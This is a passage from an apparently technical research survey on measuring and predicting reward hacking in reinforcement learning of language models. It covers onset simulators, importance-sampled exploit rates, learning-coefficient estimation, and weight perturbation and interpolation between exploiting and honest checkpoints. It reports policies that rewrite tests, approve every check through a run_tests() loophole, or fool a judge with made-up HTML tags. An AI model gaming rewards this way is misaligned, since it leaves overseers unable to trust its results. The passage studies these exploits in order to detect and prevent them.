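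Lyu and colleagues tested a score based on the same idea that also subtracts the policy's average acceptance rate from the pattern's acceptance rate. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation of exploited from unexploited patterns and 0.5 is chance, it reached 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure. It did better mainly because it ranked patterns on easy problems lower.

Deng and colleagues' label also covers rollouts in which the exploit adds no reward, such as failed attempts and correct programs with rigged tests. Two policies with the same initial hacking rate may therefore differ in how often the exploit increases their reward.

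SimHack, a simulator by Deng and colleagues, shows how much the initial rates can help predict onset when combined with a model of training. It starts from each problem's measured probabilities of correct, hacking and other rollouts. At every simulated step, it samples outcomes, weights them as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities on all the problems using effects learned from real runs. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onsets were off by 11.3% on average, or 12.9% without the recipe that appears never to have reached onset. The rank correlation between predicted and real medians was 0.85.

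SimHack also estimates how strongly hacking on one problem spreads to others, which doesn't depend only on how often a failure occurs. One of the problems with the strongest estimated effect has a printed exploit that returns 0 if the input is 1 and otherwise returns the input.

The initial exploit probability becomes less informative after the first exploit takes over. In three of Lyu and colleagues' six runs with two planted patterns, the pattern with lower exposure had replaced the one that took over first by step 300. The judge accepted the lower-exposure pattern more often.

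### Estimating rates too low to count

Ruling out an exploit by its initial probability, p₀, takes a very large sample. If m rollouts from the starting policy contain no exploit, the 95% upper bound on p₀ is about 3/m. Suppose a training run has 102,400 rollouts and training doesn't change the exploit's probability. To show that the run has less than a 5% chance of sampling the exploit, an experimenter would need about 6 million exploit-free rollouts from the starting policy, or 60 times as many as the run itself.

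EleutherAI tried to reduce this cost with importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers trained a copy of the model to give exploiting solutions without any reasoning. They let the copy reason before answering, took the first few words of its reasoning, and had the original model continue from them. If y is such an opening, P(y) its probability under the original model and Q(y) its probability under the copy, the estimate is

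p̂ = average of E × P(y)/Q(y),

where E is 1 if the completed solution exploits the checker and 0 if not. An opening that the copy produces a million times as often as the original model thus counts for a millionth.

EleutherAI trained the model, GPT-OSS-20b, by supervised fine-tuning on other types of exploit. The table compares the estimates with rates from direct sampling at successive checkpoints.

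| Checkpoint | Importance sampling | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low at the first three checkpoints and about 35 times too low at checkpoint 25. From checkpoint 44 they were within a factor of six, though an estimate of 140% shows how much a few heavily weighted samples can distort the average. The early errors would be dangerous in a safety test. The first estimate implies a 0.03% chance of seeing any exploit in 102,400 rollouts, while the directly measured rate implies about 30 exploits. The measured rate rests on only two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts, but even its lowest plausible value is thousands of times the first estimate.

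The method failed because it mostly sampled the wrong kind of reasoning. The copy's openings usually showed an intention to exploit the checker, whereas early in training most of the original model's exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploiting code. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, while at checkpoint 44 only 32 of 192 lacked one. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the samples cover every likely route to the event, and these samples almost entirely missed the ordinary reasoning that produced most early exploits.

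The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first three checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that later exceeded a 10% rate from those that did not. The trend over the first two scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EleutherAI warns that this was an easy test, since eight of the ten negative cases came from models it had never trained to exploit. Supervised fine-tuning also raises an exploit's probability by showing the model examples, whether or not the model would have sampled one itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the trend would predict exploits in reinforcement learning, where a rare exploit may show no trend until the policy samples it.

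## Estimating the learning coefficient of exploiting and honest solutions

Suppose a seed sweep has produced ten models that rewrite the tests and ten that solve the problems. One way to compare their local breadth is to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of each, the exponent λ in

V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ,

where V(c) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum.

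### The exponent with two weights

Take two weights, x and y, each between −1 and 1. For the round bowl x² + y², the area is πc and λ = 1, as before. If the loss is x²y², it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minimum is a cross made up of both axes. The weights near this cross cover an area of

4√c × (1 + ½ ln(1/c)).

Here λ = ½, but the logarithm slows the shrinking. The full definition in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by multiplying c^λ by ln(1/c)^(m − 1), where the whole number m is 1 for the bowl and 2 for the cross.

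| Tolerance c | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

From one row to the next, the bowl's area falls by a factor of 100. The cross's area falls by factors of 5.9 and then 7.1, which correspond to exponents of 0.39 and 0.43. The cross's exponent is ½ only in the limit of very small tolerances, so any measurement of it at a finite tolerance will be somewhat off.

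For a bowl in d dimensions, λ = d/2, so a network with a million weights and an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum would have an LLC of 500,000. Real networks have many directions in which the weights can change without raising the loss, and these lower λ. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance is halved. They prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, so stretching the weight axes can make a minimum look steeper without changing its LLC.

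### Estimating it by noisy sampling

Nobody can measure V(c) directly in a large network. Lau and colleagues instead start a random walk at the trained weights, w*. Each step combines a move down the gradient with random noise, and the estimate depends on how far the average loss along the walk rises above the loss at w*. If the minimum is broad, most of the noise raises the loss only slightly.

An ideal walk visits each setting of the weights with a frequency proportional to e^(−Bc), where c is the excess loss there and B is a number the experimenter chooses. If the volume within c grows as c^λ, the amount of weight space with an excess loss close to c is proportional to c^(λ−1). The average excess loss is therefore

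∫ c^λ e^(−Bc) dc / ∫ c^(λ−1) e^(−Bc) dc = λ/B,

and multiplying it by B gives λ. Papers usually write B as nβ, where n is the number of data points and β is called the inverse temperature.

The practical version is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

1. Measure the loss L(w*) at the checkpoint.
2. At each step, compute the gradient on a small batch and change the weights by (ε/2) × [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)], plus Gaussian noise of variance ε in every weight. The term with γ pulls the walk back towards the checkpoint.
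3. Discard the early steps, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ.
5. Repeat with several independent walks, called chains, and compare their estimates.

For a policy, the loss is the regret, the highest average reward any policy can earn minus this policy's average reward. The batch at each step consists of new rollouts from the perturbed policy.

### Settings to check

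Even with perfect sampling, the estimate depends on nβ. On the cross, where the true value is 0.5, a perfect sampler that stays within the square would return 0.31 for nβ = 30, 0.39 for nβ = 1,000 and 0.44 for nβ = 1,000,000.

The pull γ can matter more. On the bowl, a perfect sampler returns 1/(1 + γ/(2nβ)) instead of 1. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) used nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200 for a small gridworld, which would give 0.91 on this bowl. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for language models, which would give 0.17. The error in their actual estimates may differ, because the effect depends on how steep the loss is. But estimates made with different values of γ can't be compared. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning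 Theory* (2026) confirmed this by repeatedly estimating the LLC of one trained model while changing only the sampler, and found that the estimate shifted steadily with the logarithm of γ.

The step size ε also needs tuning. Large steps make the walk unstable, and very small steps keep it so close to the checkpoint that the estimate is near zero. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes choosing ε by trying a grid of values for ε and nβ on a few checkpoints and looking for a range in which the estimate stops depending on ε. The paper used eight chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each.

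Elliott and colleagues list three ways in which sampling around a policy can fail:

- The walk finds policies that are better than the checkpoint, so the sampler is in effect training the model. The estimate then comes out too low, or even negative.
- The walk wanders off among useless policies. In supervised learning the loss would keep rising and make this obvious, but a policy's regret can't exceed a fixed maximum, so the chain may look as if it has settled.
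- The walk stays so close to the checkpoint that noise in the measured reward swamps the change in regret.

Exploits add another difficulty because a loophole may affect only a few tasks. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves that chains run on two data distributions stay close together if the difference between the distributions barely changes the model's gradients. If a loophole matters on 1% of the tasks, an LLC measured over all tasks may therefore not reflect it at all. The experimenter should also estimate the LLC on the affected tasks alone.

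### The regret landscape

The theory behind the LLC covered only learning from fixed data until Elliott and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning in a January 2026 paper, revised in November. They imagine a learner that keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and updates it after every trajectory (one complete episode). Weights that imply high regret lose probability. Because other policies produced the trajectories, the learner reweights each trajectory by how likely the policy being evaluated was to produce it.

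After n trajectories, the probability near a local minimum of the regret is roughly e^(−F), where

F = nG + λ ln n

and G is the regret at that minimum. The learner favours the region with the lowest F. The cost of regret grows in proportion to n, but the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm, so the learner should start with simple policies that earn little and move on to complex ones that earn more.

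Gradient training is not this idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two open. They tested whether real training shows the same pattern. In their gridworld, a mouse must reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. There are only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly. They trained 25 convolutional networks with different seeds and estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each stage of training.

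| Stage | What the policy does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The regret fell in sudden drops, and the LLC rose sharply at each drop, as the theory predicts. Late in stage 3, the LLC gradually fell although the policy hardly changed. Training was apparently moving to weights that implemented the same policy more simply.

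Heading for the corner is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in some situations. It is not a reward exploit, because the reward is correct and the policy earns less than the best policy. Elliott and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that similar reasoning applies to reward hacking. For example, a reward model trained on human preferences may learn that longer answers are better, because this rule is simpler than a full account of quality.

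### How long a simpler policy can stay ahead

Suppose one policy has δG more regret than another, but an LLC that is lower by δλ. The two have the same F when

n/ln n = δλ/δG.

With δλ = 100 and δG = 0.01, the right-hand side is 10,000, which gives n ≈ 117,000 trajectories. After 10,000 trajectories, the penalty for extra complexity is 100 × ln 10,000 ≈ 921 and the penalty for extra regret is 100, so the learner favors the simpler policy. After a million trajectories, the penalties are 1,382 and 10,000, so it favors the policy with lower regret.

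| Regret gap δG | Trajectories until the complex policy wins (δλ = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,100 |
| 0.01 | 117,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 million |

Here G is regret under the proxy reward, so the policy with lower regret may be the exploit. If an exploit earns 0.01 more proxy reward than the honest solution but its LLC is 100 higher, the idealised learner favours the honest solution for the first 117,000 trajectories. If the exploit earns more and has a lower LLC, the learner favours it from the start.

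When the exploiting and honest solutions earn exactly the same reward, as in the run_tests() environment, only the LLC matters. The odds in favour of the solution with the lower LLC then grow as n to the power δλ. If the LLCs differ by 5, the odds reach about 10²⁰ after 10,000 trajectories, ignoring constant factors. Small differences in LLC would decide which solution real training reached if it behaved like this, but the formula has no term for how often the current policy samples the exploit.

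### Comparing exploiting and honest checkpoints

A fair comparison keeps everything the same except the behaviour:

1. Train many seeds from one starting model in the environment with the loophole, and as many in a copy without it. Use the same architecture and algorithm settings for both.
2. Label each checkpoint with the same detector, and keep those that almost always exploit or almost never do.
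3. Match the two groups on proxy reward. In the gridworld, the LLC rose as regret fell, so an undertrained honest model could look simpler than a finished exploiting one for that reason alone.
4. Match them on time since the reward levelled off as well, because the LLC can drift after the policy has settled.
5. Estimate every LLC with the same loss, tasks and sampler settings. The loss should be the proxy regret in the environment with the loophole, even for models trained in the copy. Elliott and colleagues note that one can estimate a model's LLC on a different regret function from the one used in training, as long as the model is at a minimum of that function too.
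6. Treat each training run as one data point. Extra chains reduce the sampling error for one model but say nothing about how models differ.

The number of runs needed depends on the spread between seeds. With a standard deviation of 85, as in stage 3 of the gridworld, an experimenter would need about 45 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 50 at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 100 would take about 12 models in each group.

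It also helps to record how often the policy exploits during the random walk. Where exploiting and honest solutions earn the same reward, the walk can drift from one to the other without increasing regret, and the resulting estimate then describes a region that contains both.

For language models, the main obstacle is the number of rollouts needed. The gridworld estimates used five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step. At those settings, a single estimate takes 144 million episodes, about seven times as many as Deng and colleagues generated in all their training runs combined. An experimenter could instead reuse stored rollouts and reweight them for each perturbed policy, but the weights quickly become extreme. If a perturbation makes each token in a 1,000-token rollout 1% more likely, the rollout's weight rises to about 21,000.

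### When the exploit pays more

The LLC is defined at a minimum. If the exploit earns more reward than the honest solution, the honest policy may not be at a minimum of the proxy regret, because exploiting slightly more often would lower the regret. The theory then doesn't apply, but the sampler will still return an estimate.

Consider a policy with a single weight x that exploits with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and suppose that exploiting earns 1 more than honest work. A nearly honest policy that exploits once in a thousand rollouts has a regret of 0.999 and sits on a gentle slope that leads down to the exploit. With the gridworld settings, nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200, a perfect sampler would return an LLC of −0.01. This number doesn't describe the honest solution, but an experimenter who rounded it to zero might conclude that the solution is extraordinarily broad. With γ = 2, the walk would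 move down the slope to the exploit, and the estimate would be about −977, which doesn't describe the honest solution either.

A real network's weights affect many behaviours at once, so an honest policy could still be a local minimum, but the experimenter would have to check. A reasonable test is to continue ordinary training for longer with large batches. If the proxy reward keeps slowly rising, the checkpoint isn't at a minimum.

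Even at a true local minimum, if some other policy earns more, the formula for F also requires the noise in the estimated regret to shrink along with the excess regret near that minimum. Elliott and colleagues prove that this holds for the best policies if no possible trajectory beats the optimal return from its starting state. In other cases, the condition has to be verified. The formula doesn't need this condition if it uses exact regret instead of sampled regret.

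| Possible remedy | Does it put the honest solution at a minimum? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use only tasks on which both solutions earn full reward | Yes | Leaves out the hard tasks |
| Score the honest models with the clean reward | Yes, if they have finished learning | Compares two different landscapes |
| Penalise any move away from the honest policy | Yes, if the penalty is strong enough | The penalty adds its own curvature |
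| Measure changes in behaviour instead of reward | Yes, always | The trade-off between regret and complexity no longer applies |
| Increase γ | No | Hides the problem |

Using only tasks on which both solutions earn full reward seems best for testing the theory, because both are then minima of the same function. But this excludes problems the honest model can't solve, and Lyu and colleagues' policies learned to exploit flawed judges on those problems. The run_tests() environment has the same limitation, because the exploit earns more than an honest attempt on problems the model can't solve.

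If the experiment includes the hard tasks, measuring changes in behaviour is the safest choice. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. A checkpoint's divergence from itself is zero, so every checkpoint is at a minimum of this measure, whatever reward it earns.

### Measuring the volume itself

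Scherlis and Belrose use KL divergence in this way, but they estimate the volume rather than the exponent. From the trained weights, they pick a random direction and search for the distance r at which the divergence passes a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With N weights, the volume of the region within the cutoff is a known constant times the average of r^N over all directions. To get a probability rather than a volume, they weight the points along each line by the distribution of the starting weights. They estimate that the chance of drawing a network that behaves like the trained language model Pythia 31M is about one in 10 to the power 360 million.

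In practice, the method almost always underestimates the volume, because the average depends on rare directions in which the region extends very far. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the others has 10⁵⁰⁰ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. But in a typical random direction, its edge is only 1.41 from the center, which would suggest a factor of about 10¹⁴⁸. A few thousand more samples would hardly help, since nearly all of them would give a similar underestimate.

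Large overestimates, by contrast, are very unlikely, since the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude or more is at most 10^(−m). The result is therefore effectively a lower bound, and the larger of two estimates for the same network is almost certainly closer to the truth. Scherlis and Belrose raise the bound by sampling flat directions more often and then correcting for the extra sampling. For large networks, they identify these directions from records that the Adam optimiser already keeps about the size of each weight's gradients. This gave clearly larger estimates, but they don't know how close these are to the true volume.

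The underestimation could also distort a comparison between exploiting and honest models. A ball of radius 3.16 has the same volume as the ellipsoid above, but the method estimates the ball's volume correctly, so it would usually make the ball seem about 350 orders of magnitude larger. If exploits tend to sit in more elongated regions than honest solutions, they could look narrower when they aren't. Scherlis and Belrose report results with and without the correction, partly because it might favour one network over another.

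Volume and exponent can also rank two solutions differently. One example is the bowl x² + y² and a much steeper cross, 1,000,000x²y². The cross still has the lower exponent, ½ against 1, but at a tolerance of 0.01 its area is only 0.004, against 0.031 for the bowl. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the order has reversed, with 0.0005 for the cross and 0.0003 for the bowl. The exponent describes how volume behaves as the tolerance shrinks to zero, which may not match the ranking at a given tolerance. Because the volume hypothesis is about volumes, a lower LLC supports a forecast from it only if the tolerance that matters in training is small enough.

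The exponent may be useless with KL divergence. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff for Pythia 31M, the volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power N/2, as it would for an ordinary bowl. Any two networks of the same size would then have the same exponent, and we could distinguish them only by their volumes. They suggest that this happens because KL divergence has fewer free directions than training loss, or because their weighting limits how much a flat direction can count.

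Their closest result to a comparison of good and bad solutions comes from "poisoned" image classifiers, which they trained to do well on the training data and badly on a separate set of images. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the normal one, even when they measured it on training images that both handled equally well. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume, and the order reversed only after about 30,000 steps. A comparison of exploiting and honest models could also depend on when the experimenter takes the checkpoints.

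### How reliable the estimates are in large models

The best way to test an LLC estimate is on a network whose true LLC is known. Deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices, are the main example. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each weight according to recent gradients. Elliott et al. and Urdshals et al. both use samplers of this type.

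No theorem guarantees that these samplers work. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum, and that deep linear networks with more than one layer exceed it. The good results may therefore not carry over to other kinds of networks.

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, so Urdshals and colleagues checked their estimates against how coarsely a model's weights can be rounded, which the LLC should predict. A model that tolerates imprecise weights should still perform well when they are rounded to a few allowed values. The researchers rounded the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found how many values each checkpoint needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number increased linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least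 0.98.

That is encouraging, but the fits leave out some checkpoints. Both quantities also rise during training, so they would be correlated even if the LLC estimate mostly tracked training time. The LLC estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. Their estimates were also unstable at β = 1/ln n, the setting the theory recommends. They therefore compare only checkpoints of a single model, with the sampler settings held constant. This standard rules out comparing models of different sizes, but exploiting and honest checkpoints that share a starting model nearly meet it.

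Estimating the learning coefficient once for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 chip, so estimating it for 45 models in each of two groups would take about 315 hours. Those times are for ordinary text prediction, and generating rollouts would add to them. Urdshals and colleagues note that their framework doesn't yet explain what a model gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

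If reinforcement learning changes only a small part of what a model does, an LLC over all the weights may mostly reflect what the exploiting and honest models have in common. An experimenter could instead let the random walk change only some of the weights, such as one layer or a small set of added weights. Elliott and colleagues propose such restricted LLCs for finding internal structure that isn't visible in the policy's behaviour. Restricting the LLC would also reduce the compute needed for sampling.

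### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to have estimated the local learning coefficient or the local volume of exploiting and honest solutions to the same proxy reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares models trained on LeetCode problems with and without access to a loophole, but it examines internal activations, not the landscape around the weights. In both models, the directions representing three concepts stayed almost the same as in the starting model (cosine similarity of at least 0.99).

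The most relevant evidence comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026), which argues that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp maxima of the proxy reward. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar answers, a proxy that jumps between them must be wrong about at least one. A policy at a sharp maximum therefore tends to give answers that the proxy scores inaccurately.

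In one experiment, the researchers trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. The policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. Its true accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) rose as the hacking began. The researchers then added a penalty on the gradient norm, which steers training towards flatter regions. The table shows accuracy on the test problems for this policy and a larger one.

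| Training method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting policy | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Penalty on the gradient norm | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The penalty helped, but this doesn't establish that the exploit was narrower than an honest solution. The gradient is zero at a maximum, however sharp the peak, so a large gradient mostly shows that the policy is still changing. For the two-option policy in the previous section, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is largest halfway through the takeover and small before and after. A takeover would therefore raise the gradient norm even if the exploit were very broad, and a penalty on the norm could work just by slowing the takeover.

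Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness more directly in a summarisation task, where they trained a 1-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model. Their measure was the largest drop in reward among 32 random perturbations of the weights. Within each phase of training, sharpness and the reward model's error fell as the gradient norm fell. But they compared moments within one run, not separate exploiting and honest models with the same reward.

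They also warn that their penalty could encourage hacking if a proxy has maxima that are flat but wrong, though they say they know of no such proxy. The run_tests() loophole may be an example, since a function that approves everything works on every problem and can be written in many ways. The protocol above could test this on problems that both kinds of model solve.

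## Perturbing weights and tracing paths between exploiting and honest models

Estimating an LLC takes many rollouts. A simpler way to measure local breadth is to change a trained model's weights by a known amount and count how often it still exploits the reward.

### Adding noise to a trained model

The experimenter can reuse the matched exploiting and honest checkpoints from the LLC comparison.

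1. Choose a range of noise sizes, such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10% of the size of the weights.
2. For each size, draw 20 sets of random noise and add the same 20 sets to every checkpoint.
3. Run each perturbed model with the loophole open to measure its exploit rate and proxy reward, then with the loophole closed to measure its clean reward.
4. Plot the average of each quantity against the noise size, and note where it falls to half its original value.

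The two conditions in step 3 are common practice. *From Rebound to Remedy* measures hacking when the model can rewrite the tests, and coding ability when it cannot. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also scores its models with the loophole disabled, and treats a model as degenerated if it gives fewer than half as many correct answers as the starting model. The same limit could mark the point where noise has simply broken an honest checkpoint.

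With 200 rollouts per condition, the procedure takes 40,000 rollouts per checkpoint. Ten exploiting and ten honest checkpoints would need 800,000 rollouts, less than 1% of the number used for one LLC estimate in the gridworld.

If the exploit rate halves at 1% noise while the honest model's clean reward halves at 3%, the exploit is the narrower solution by this measure. If the exploiting model's clean reward rises as the exploit disappears, the noise has removed the exploit and left the ability to write code. But if its clean reward stays low because the model now writes broken programs, the noise has damaged skills that both solutions need.

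An exploit can also look broad just because it is short. If noise makes the model get one token in a thousand wrong, a 20-token test function that always passes comes out intact 98% of the time, and a 300-token program comes out intact 74% of the time. This difference in local breadth is real, but any short learned behavior would show it. A useful control is a model trained in the same way to add some harmless short text, such as a fixed comment.

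Ackermann and colleagues used the largest drop in reward, which tends to grow with the number of perturbations, so averages are easier to compare between studies.

### Scaling the noise fairly

Rescaling a network's weights can change its apparent sharpness without changing its behaviour. For example, a network with one hidden unit that computes v × max(0, w × x) gives the same outputs with w = 1 and v = 1 as with w = 100 and v = 0.01. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight typically changes the output by about 14% in the first case and about 1,000% in the second, where the noise is ten times as large as v.

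The weights of transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also be changed in ways that don't affect behaviour. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts these changes into four classes. For example, the attention mechanism depends on the product of the query and key matrices, so doubling one and halving the other has no effect. Reordering the hidden units also leaves behaviour the same, but it doesn't bias the test, since equal noise on every weight looks the same after reordering.

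The usual remedy is to scale the noise to each matrix. For a matrix W with n entries, use

W + s × (‖W‖/√n) × ε,

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, ε is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers, and s is the relative noise size. With s = 0.01, the noise is about 1% as large as the matrix, whether or not someone has doubled it.

This doesn't cover every case. For example, if one stretches the query matrix in a single direction and shrinks the key matrix to match, the noise will affect the two unevenly. Rather than relying only on weight units, it helps to plot exploit rates against the damage to ordinary text, measured as the KL divergence from the unperturbed model, and compare them at equal damage.

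The problem is much smaller for two checkpoints from one pretrained model, because reinforcement learning hardly changes the size of the weights. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 4 billion weights on the arithmetic game Countdown. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 74.5%, and the square root of the sum of squared weight changes was 1.00. Adding identical noise to two such checkpoints is therefore already close to a fair comparison.

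### Moving along the direction of training

Random noise mostly moves the model in directions unrelated to its training. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 in each of 4 billion weights has a length of about 95, far more than the GRPO update. But its component along that update is typically only 0.0015, so it almost never reverses the training. An exploit could therefore persist under a great deal of random noise and still disappear after a tiny change in the right direction.

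Hoy and colleagues' other measurement fills this gap. They started from the base model and moved along the trained update, using

θ_base + m × Δθ/‖Δθ‖,

where Δθ is the update and m the distance, with random directions as a control. Along the GRPO direction, accuracy climbed to its trained level within a very short distance, then fell quickly once the model went further than training had taken it. An experimenter could repeat this with an exploiting model and plot the exploit rate against m. If the exploit vanishes when the update shrinks by a tenth, it is fragile in that direction, whatever the random noise showed.

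### Interpolating between two checkpoints

The noise test examines one solution at a time. To find out whether an exploiting and an honest solution belong to the same high-reward region, the experimenter can blend their weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_honest + αθ_exploit.

At α = 0 this is the honest model, and at α = 1 the exploiting one. Theus and colleagues define the barrier as the largest amount by which the loss along the path exceeds a straight line between the endpoint losses. With J for the average proxy reward, the equivalent is

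B = max over α of [(1 − α)J(θ_honest) + αJ(θ_exploit) − J(θ(α))].

In the invented results below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of rollouts that earn full proxy reward, and the second is the percentage that exploit.

| α | Smooth change | Sudden switch | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| 0.25 | 90 / 20 | 90 / 1 | 45 / 2 |
| 0.5 | 90 / 46 | 89 / 4 | 6 / 1 |
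| 0.75 | 90 / 72 | 90 / 86 | 50 / 44 |
| 1 | 90 / 88 | 90 / 88 | 90 / 88 |

In the first column, the model gradually replaces honest answers with exploits and loses no reward, so the exploit is not an isolated point. The exploit in the second column is not isolated either, even though the behaviour jumps, because a probability can jump while its log-odds change steadily. If the log-odds of the exploit rise evenly from −7 to 7 along the path, the exploit rate goes from 10% to 90% in about a third of the distance. If they rise from −20 to 20, it does so in about a ninth. Plotting the log-odds shows whether the underlying change was abrupt.

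In the third column, the halfway model can neither solve the problems nor cheat, and the barrier is 84 points. The straight line leaves the high-reward region, though a curved path might stay inside it.

Sampling error produces a small apparent barrier even when there is no true one, because B is measured at the worst point. With nine intermediate models, 200 rollouts per model and a true success rate of 90%, B would average about 3 points.

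Training also won't necessarily follow a path just because it has no barrier. If the proxy reward is the same all along the path, it doesn't push training towards either end.

### Why a control pair is necessary

Low-loss paths between models are common whether or not one of the models exploits its reward. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) write that loss usually stays low along a straight path between two models' weights if the models share the early part of their training or if one model's units have been rearranged to match the other's. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model meet the first condition.

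This is expected for small updates. If each token's logit changes roughly in proportion to the change in the weights, the halfway model's logits are about the average of the endpoints' logits. The usual training loss is a convex function of the logits, so it cannot rise above the straight line between the endpoints' losses. Reward has no such guarantee, because a halfway model might start a program in one model's style and finish it in the other's, and the result might not run.

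The experimenter therefore also needs to measure the barrier between two honest models from different seeds, and ideally between two exploiting ones. If the honest pair has no barrier and the mixed pair has a large one, ordinary variation between seeds does not explain the separation between the exploit and the honest solution. If neither pair has a barrier, the result may only reflect the models' common starting point. If both pairs have large barriers, training has moved the models too far for straight-line paths between them to be informative.

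Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues ran a control of this kind on ordinary mathematics training in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (June 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B with several methods on the same set of solutions from a stronger model, then interpolated between the resulting models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates every solution, RIFT weights each solution by its reward, offline GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, and DPO learns from pairs of better and worse solutions. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct final answer directly after the question.

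| Path | Loss at the start | Loss at the end | Description by Nikolich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to offline GRPO | 2.06 | 4.93 | Steady rise, no barrier |
| Offline GRPO to RIFT | 4.93 | 2.25 | Steady fall, no barrier |
| RIFT to DPO | 2.25 | 8.64 | Sharp barrier past halfway |

For the control, they trained the same method with two seeds. The two updates pointed in very different directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.07 and 0.36 depending on the learning rate (1 means the same direction). Yet the loss at the midpoint differed by only 0.004 from what a barrier-free path would give, so different directions are poor evidence of separate regions.

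Another proposed sign of hacking is a sharp rotation of updates away from the directions of clean training, which *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports in hacking runs. This rotation could be a useful warning, but it doesn't establish that the exploit lies across a barrier.

The barrier on the path to DPO is weaker evidence than it sounds. Past the halfway point, the reported losses are 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, the last being the loss of the DPO model itself. A straight line between the endpoints is already at 5.45 halfway, so these figures imply a barrier of at most 1.6 by the definition above, and perhaps none. The high loss at the end is also partly due to how loss was measured. The DPO model was the most accurate of the six, at 93.5% on the GSM8K test against 87–88% for the others, but it reasons at length before answering,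 so it is unlikely to give a bare answer straight after the question. The DPO run also had a learning rate ten times lower and about 40 times fewer training examples.

An experiment on exploits can avoid the measurement problem by scoring rollouts sampled from each blended model. It should also use the same training settings for the exploiting and honest models, because Nikolich and colleagues found that a tenfold change in learning rate alone reduced the cosine similarity between the updates to about 0.55.

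### Curved paths

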